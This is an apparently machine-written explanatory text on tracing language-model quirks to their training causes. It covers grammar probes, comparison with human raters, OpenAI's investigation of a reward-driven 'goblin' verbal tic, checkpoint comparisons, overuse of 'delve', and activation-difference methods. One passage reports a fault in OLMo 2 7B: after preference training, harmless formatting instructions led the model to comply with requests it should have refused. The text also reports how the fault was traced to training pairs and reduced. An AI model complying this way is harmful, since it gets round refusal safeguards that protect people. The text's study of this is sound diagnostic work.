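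Another method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's activations. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell ordinary sentences from copies damaged by adding, removing or shuffling words, using the activations at the end of each sentence. The probe did better than sentence probabilities on standard tests of English grammar, including tests of single sentences. It did worse at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, so it seems to respond mainly to grammar.

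The probe also worked to some extent in languages it had not been trained on. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, the English probe ranked a random grammatical Swedish sentence above a random ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for probabilities. On matched pairs in Dutch, however, probabilities were slightly better. The result weakens the claim that these models don't represent grammar separately from probability, but it doesn't show that they use this information when they generate text.

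Investigators should use a measurement that matches their claim about the deviation. A chatbot's answers to questions are the right evidence for whether it gives users wrong advice about grammar. To find out whether it writes ungrammatical sentences, the tester should look at its writing or the probabilities it assigns to sentences. A model may well tell users that escalators are vehicles but not treat them as vehicles in other tasks.

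Testers outside the company that runs a model often can't get its token probabilities. Hu and Levy report that two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI removed the option to obtain arbitrary token probabilities from one of its models. With a closed chatbot, a tester can estimate a word's probability by sampling many continuations of the same text, but a rare word requires a very large number of samples.

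### Giving people the same test

A strange answer is evidence of a deviation only if people wouldn't give it under the same conditions. *Language models and psychological sciences* cites a finding that about 20% of people think 400 is "more even" than 798. A tester who assumed people never make such mistakes would wrongly call the same answer from a model nonstandard.

Testing people and models under the same conditions takes more than asking them the same question. Dentella and colleagues gave people the same question as the models but also told the people which key to press, and this small difference mattered. They also discarded the data of 14 people who failed simple attention checks. Models should get a similar check for misunderstood instructions, or the comparison will favour people. Each person judged ten sentences ten times in one session, and their answers became more accurate and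 more stable as they went on. A model that gets every question in a new conversation can't improve this way, because it has no memory of the earlier questions.

The average human answer is often a poor standard. Hu and colleagues looked at individual participants in Dentella's study and found that one group rejected sentences that use "themselves" for one person, as the researchers expected, while another group accepted them. People also accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" 43% of the time, although the researchers had labelled them ungrammatical. These responses look more like real variation in English than lapses of attention.

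Suppose 20 people accept all of ten disputed sentences and 20 others accept none, so the average is five. A model that accepts five matches the average but doesn't resemble anyone in the study, while a model that accepts all ten is far from the average but gives the same answers as half the participants.

It is better to give the model a score of the same kind as each individual and see where it falls among them. If $n$ people take the test and the model behaves like another member of the same population, the chance that it has the highest or lowest score of all is

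$$\frac{2}{n+1}$$

Dentella's study had only ten people for each kind of sentence. If there are no ties, an ordinary eleventh person would fall outside the range of those ten about 18% of the time. With 39 people, the chance falls to 5%. A tester who compares a model with people on many concepts needs even more people or has to correct for the number of comparisons.

Overall scores can hide differences, since a model might accept as many sentences as a typical person but not the same ones. A tester can calculate how often each person agrees with the majority of the others, and compare this with how often the model agrees with the majority of people. If 39 people range from 70% to 95% and the model scores 55%, the model is unusual even though people disagree among themselves.

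It also helps to ask each person the same question several times. If people say yes to a sentence 40% of the time overall, everyone could be undecided, or 40% of them could always say yes and the rest always say no. In the first case, a model that says yes in 40% of its samples would be quite normal. In the second, it would be less consistent than any of the people, and a model that always said yes would match the minority.

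## Tracing a deviation to its cause in training

Once testers have shown that a deviation is stable, a developer may want to know which part of training produced it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in detail how the company investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins.

### The goblin investigation

In November 2025, users complained that OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 model was overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. At the time, staff didn't find this especially alarming.

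A few months later, both users and staff noticed a much bigger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI looked at which conversations the goblins appeared in. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the chatbot, and the one called "Nerdy" worked by adding hidden instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response, relative to all other responses, was therefore

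$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

Mentions of goblins were spread less evenly than they should have been if the models had picked up a fashion from the internet. The habit had also grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was strengthening it.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out from the others because it tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

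This reward applied only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training with and without the instructions, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. As a hypothetical example, mentions might triple from 30 to 90 per thousand answers with the instructions, and from 0.4 to 1.2 without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training to other responses.

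Reusing the models' answers could then have strengthened the habit. Developers often include a model's own answers in the data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns from example answers. If some of these examples mention goblins, the next model will mention them more readily, and its answers may also become examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

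OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing the creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. Employees noticed this while testing it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions. According to *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings*, users later discovered the instruction, which told the model not to mention the creatures unless they were strictly relevant.

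### What OpenAI's account doesn't establish

The reward is unlikely to have favoured the creatures by chance. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but a share of 76.2% requires at least 21 (16 out of 21). If the reward had no tendency either way and the datasets were independent, it would favour the creatures in 16 or more of 21 datasets only about 1% of the time.

However, answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. OpenAI could have checked whether the word itself raised the score by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answers and scoring them again, but it reports no such test. Peng and colleagues did something similar with the Mandarin construction "not X, but Y". They reordered it as "Y, not X" and scored both versions with five reward models, which are programs that rate answers during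 training. When the correction was unneeded, three of the five still scored the original order higher in 68–77% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

The evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy training is weaker. Another reward, or the reused answers, could also have raised mentions both with and without the Nerdy instructions. A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and repeat this with several seeds. OpenAI doesn't report running such a test, and its wording is cautious.

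Mentions of goblins fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but this is little evidence about training. Total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds, without any change to the model, if answers to the requests that used to get Nerdy answers had mentioned goblins at the rate found elsewhere. The recurrence in GPT-5.5 is better evidence that the habit didn't depend on the Nerdy instructions, but it doesn't show how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from the reused answers.

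The account also gives no absolute rates, no comparison with human writing and no figures for a model trained after the fixes. Outsiders can't rerun the investigation to fill these gaps because they don't have the reward, the training data or the intermediate versions of the models. OpenAI's explanation is plausible and fits everything it reports, but its figures directly support only the concentration in one personality setting and the reward's tendency.

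### From symptom to cause

OpenAI's search suggests a procedure for tracing other deviations. Investigators find the prompts on which the deviation is most common. They then compare saved copies of the model (checkpoints) from before and after each training stage to find where the deviation grew, and search that stage's data for a cause. Finally, they remove the suspected cause and retrain the model.

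Outsiders can do the first step on any chatbot by changing the language, subject and instructions and comparing how often the deviation appears, as in the calculation for the goblins. If the deviation is strongly concentrated under particular conditions, that is a good clue to its cause, but it can mislead. In the experiments by Qin's team, sentences that a model only had to copy determined how it formed questions, so the cause was in the data for a different task.

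#### Comparing checkpoints

Parikh asked OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, to pick a word about 200 times at each stage of its training. The base model never picked "serendipity". After supervised fine-tuning, "serendipity" was the most common answer, with 27 of 198 (14%). Its share then fell to 7% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and to 2% after reinforcement learning. Someone who compared only the base and finished models would have seen a rise from 0% to 2% and could easily have missed the peak after supervised fine-tuning.

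Part of any change after fine-tuning comes from the model learning to answer questions at all. To get round this, Parikh also looked at the probabilities models gave to the most popular answers in each of the 96 categories. The base models already ranked the most popular of these first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can therefore make visible a preference that began in pretraining.

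Peng and colleagues tracked the Mandarin construction through training in five families of open models. It became more frequent after supervised fine-tuning in all five, and rose again after DPO in Tülu and OLMo, the two families with a DPO checkpoint. The preferred answers in the DPO data contained it more often than the rejected ones, by 14.7% for Tülu 3 and 26.5% for OLMo 2.

But 10 of the 12 open checkpoints used the construction less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 for people and 2.4 to 8.7 for the commercial models. The open models therefore became more like the commercial ones in this respect without overusing the construction. The main cause of the overuse may be missing from their training data. Peng and colleagues accept that only controlled retraining could show which training stage or data is responsible.

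Outsiders can usually compare only the released versions of a commercial model, and the model behind a name can change. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that on 25 September 2026 Xiaomi replaced one of its models with a version designed to repeat itself less, but kept the same API name.

#### Searching the data and retraining

Parikh found "serendipity" in 395 of the 2.15 million examples in OLMo's fine-tuning data, or about one in 5,400. Some of these examples show a model using a made-up tool that returns random words, and "serendipity" was the word it returned most often (21 times). This might be the source of the habit, but Parikh acknowledges that the link is only a correlation.

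A word search can't trace a deviation that isn't tied to particular words. Investigators can instead try to estimate how much each training example contributed to the deviation. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains that this is hard because training spreads one example's effect so thinly over a model's parameters that the effect is difficult to distinguish from noise.

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) compared activations to look for the cause of a fault in OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, harmless formatting instructions sometimes led the model to comply with a request it should have refused. For prompts that showed the fault, they fed the pre-DPO model both its own answer and the post-DPO model's answer, and took the difference between the average activations for the two. They did the same with the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,341 pairs used for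 DPO. They suspected a pair of contributing to the fault if its difference pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference for the faulty prompts.

They then modified the 30,000 most suspect pairs and repeated the whole DPO stage. Removing the pairs reduced the fault by 63%, to 2.9% of responses, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it by 78%, to 1.7%. Two other ways of picking pairs were less effective. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the data changed the behaviour. Since removal didn't eliminate the fault, these pairs were probably not its only cause.

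Each test took a full DPO run, so Xiao and Aranguri tested only one fault. Anyone who repeats the experiment for another deviation should also remove the same number of randomly chosen pairs for comparison, and use several seeds.

### Why models overuse "delve"

Juzek and Ward argue that chatbots overuse words such as "delve" at least partly because of learning from human feedback, a term they use for both reinforcement learning from ratings and DPO. On their account, raters slightly prefer answers that contain certain words, and training on the raters' choices makes those words more likely.

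They first compared the base version of Llama 3.2 3B with Instruct, the post-trained version. Each version continued 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were common. Instruct used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, and the base version used it 0.6 times. For the verb "underscore", the rates were 124.9 and 4.3. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and it also used all but one of them more often than the human authors did.

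The individual ratios are rough. The base version's rate for "nuanced" comes from only one or two uses, and "radar" is on the list because several of the abstracts were about radar. Still, the overall pattern is good evidence that much of the overuse appears after pretraining.

It is weaker evidence about human feedback, because post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward set this aside because fine-tuning wasn't known to cause overuse. That assumption now looks doubtful, since the open checkpoints showed changes at that stage for one-word answers and the Mandarin construction. A model may also copy habits from examples that earlier chatbots wrote, as apparently happened with the goblins.

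#### The experiment with raters

More direct evidence about human feedback comes from Juzek and Ward's experiment with 400 people, who preferred, 52.4% of the time, the abstract with more of the words that Instruct favours. A simple test finds this significantly different from 50%, but it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although about 213 people gave roughly 19 each. (The researchers had excluded the rest, mostly for failing attention checks.)

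A second analysis allowed for differences between people and between pairs. It gave the same 52.4%, but the reported significance test compares this figure with 0%, not 50%. The published numbers imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95% interval of 49.3% to 55.5%. Because the interval includes 50%, the experiment doesn't clearly show that people prefer these words.

The experiment can't show anything about "delve", because the researchers removed every abstract that contained it or another of the 21 best-known chatbot words. They removed these abstracts because many people now dislike "delve". "Nuanced" seems to have put participants off as well. People chose the abstract with more chatbot words 46.6% of the time when that abstract contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward found a similar reaction to "delve" in an earlier experiment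 with 201 people in India. These reactions don't rule out human feedback as the original cause, since the people who rated the first chatbots had no reason to associate such words with AI.

Even if the preference is real, training would have to magnify it greatly. In a standard theory of preference training, a rater prefers one answer to another with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta r})$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. A preference of 52.4% gives $\Delta r\approx 0.096$. Training then pushes the model towards higher rewards, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum, the odds of the preferred answer over the other have changed by a factor of

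$$e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.1$ the factor is 2.6, and with $\beta=0.02$ it is about 120. A slight preference could therefore produce a small or a large change, depending on the penalty. These factors apply to whole abstracts that differ in many words, so the effect on any one word would usually be smaller.

Juzek and Ward leave open why raters would prefer such words. Some people have suggested that the words are more common in the raters' dialects, but follow-up research hasn't confirmed this. Raters who skim unfamiliar text might take impressive words as a sign of quality. In some cases, human preferences need not be involved. For example, 20 language models wrote the answers in OLMo 2's DPO data, and GPT-4o graded them.

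Wu and colleagues seem right to conclude in their review that preference training is a plausible contributor to overused words but that the mechanism is unsettled. Researchers could settle the question for one open model by replacing "delve" with "explore" in the preferred answers, changing nothing else, and retraining from the same fine-tuned checkpoint with several seeds. If the retrained models used "delve" much less than copies trained on the original answers, the preference data would be a cause. If not, the researchers could repeat the test on the supervised fine-tuning examples.

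### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

Investigators may have a model from before and after fine-tuning but not the data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that the two models alone can sometimes reveal what the data were about. They ran both on 10,000 ordinary web texts and recorded the activations halfway through the network for the first five tokens. They then averaged the differences at each position $j$:

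$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the list of activations at token $j$ of text $i$. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, so if fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles relevant prompts, these averages should contain almost no information about the subject of the fine-tuning.

To interpret the averages, the researchers translated them into the tokens they most resembled. They also added the averages to the model's activations while it wrote, to exaggerate whatever fine-tuning had changed. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks" and "investments". With the averages added, this model promoted high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

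They tested the method on 33 models that they or others had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as loving cats or believing false facts about baking. An AI agent had to work out what each model had been trained to do. It identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases when it had the activation results and could ask each model five questions, but in only 39% when it could ask 50 questions and had no activation results.

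The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by keeping the idea of baking active all the time. Removing the difference from the fine-tuned models' activations made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and made two of the three tested better at predicting ordinary text.

Minder and colleagues warn that these narrowly trained models make detection look easier than it is. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace, and mixing unrelated web text into the narrow data removed most of it. Even one web text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the trace considerably, though one model then also learned the false facts less well. A habit such as overusing "delve" comes from training that covers many subjects, so this method could easily miss it. The 91% doesn't indicate how often the method would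 find the cause of a deviation in a commercial chatbot.

The fault that Xiao and Aranguri traced is a more realistic test because it arose during ordinary post-training. They compared activations for answers that had changed, instead of averaging over unrelated text. Before focusing on that fault, they had made the same kind of comparison on a random sample of user prompts and also found harmless changes, such as bold titles and longer replies to "Hi". Investigators will therefore probably find the cause of a subtle habit more easily with prompts that bring it out, but they also need the preference data and both checkpoints, which only the developer has for most commercial models.
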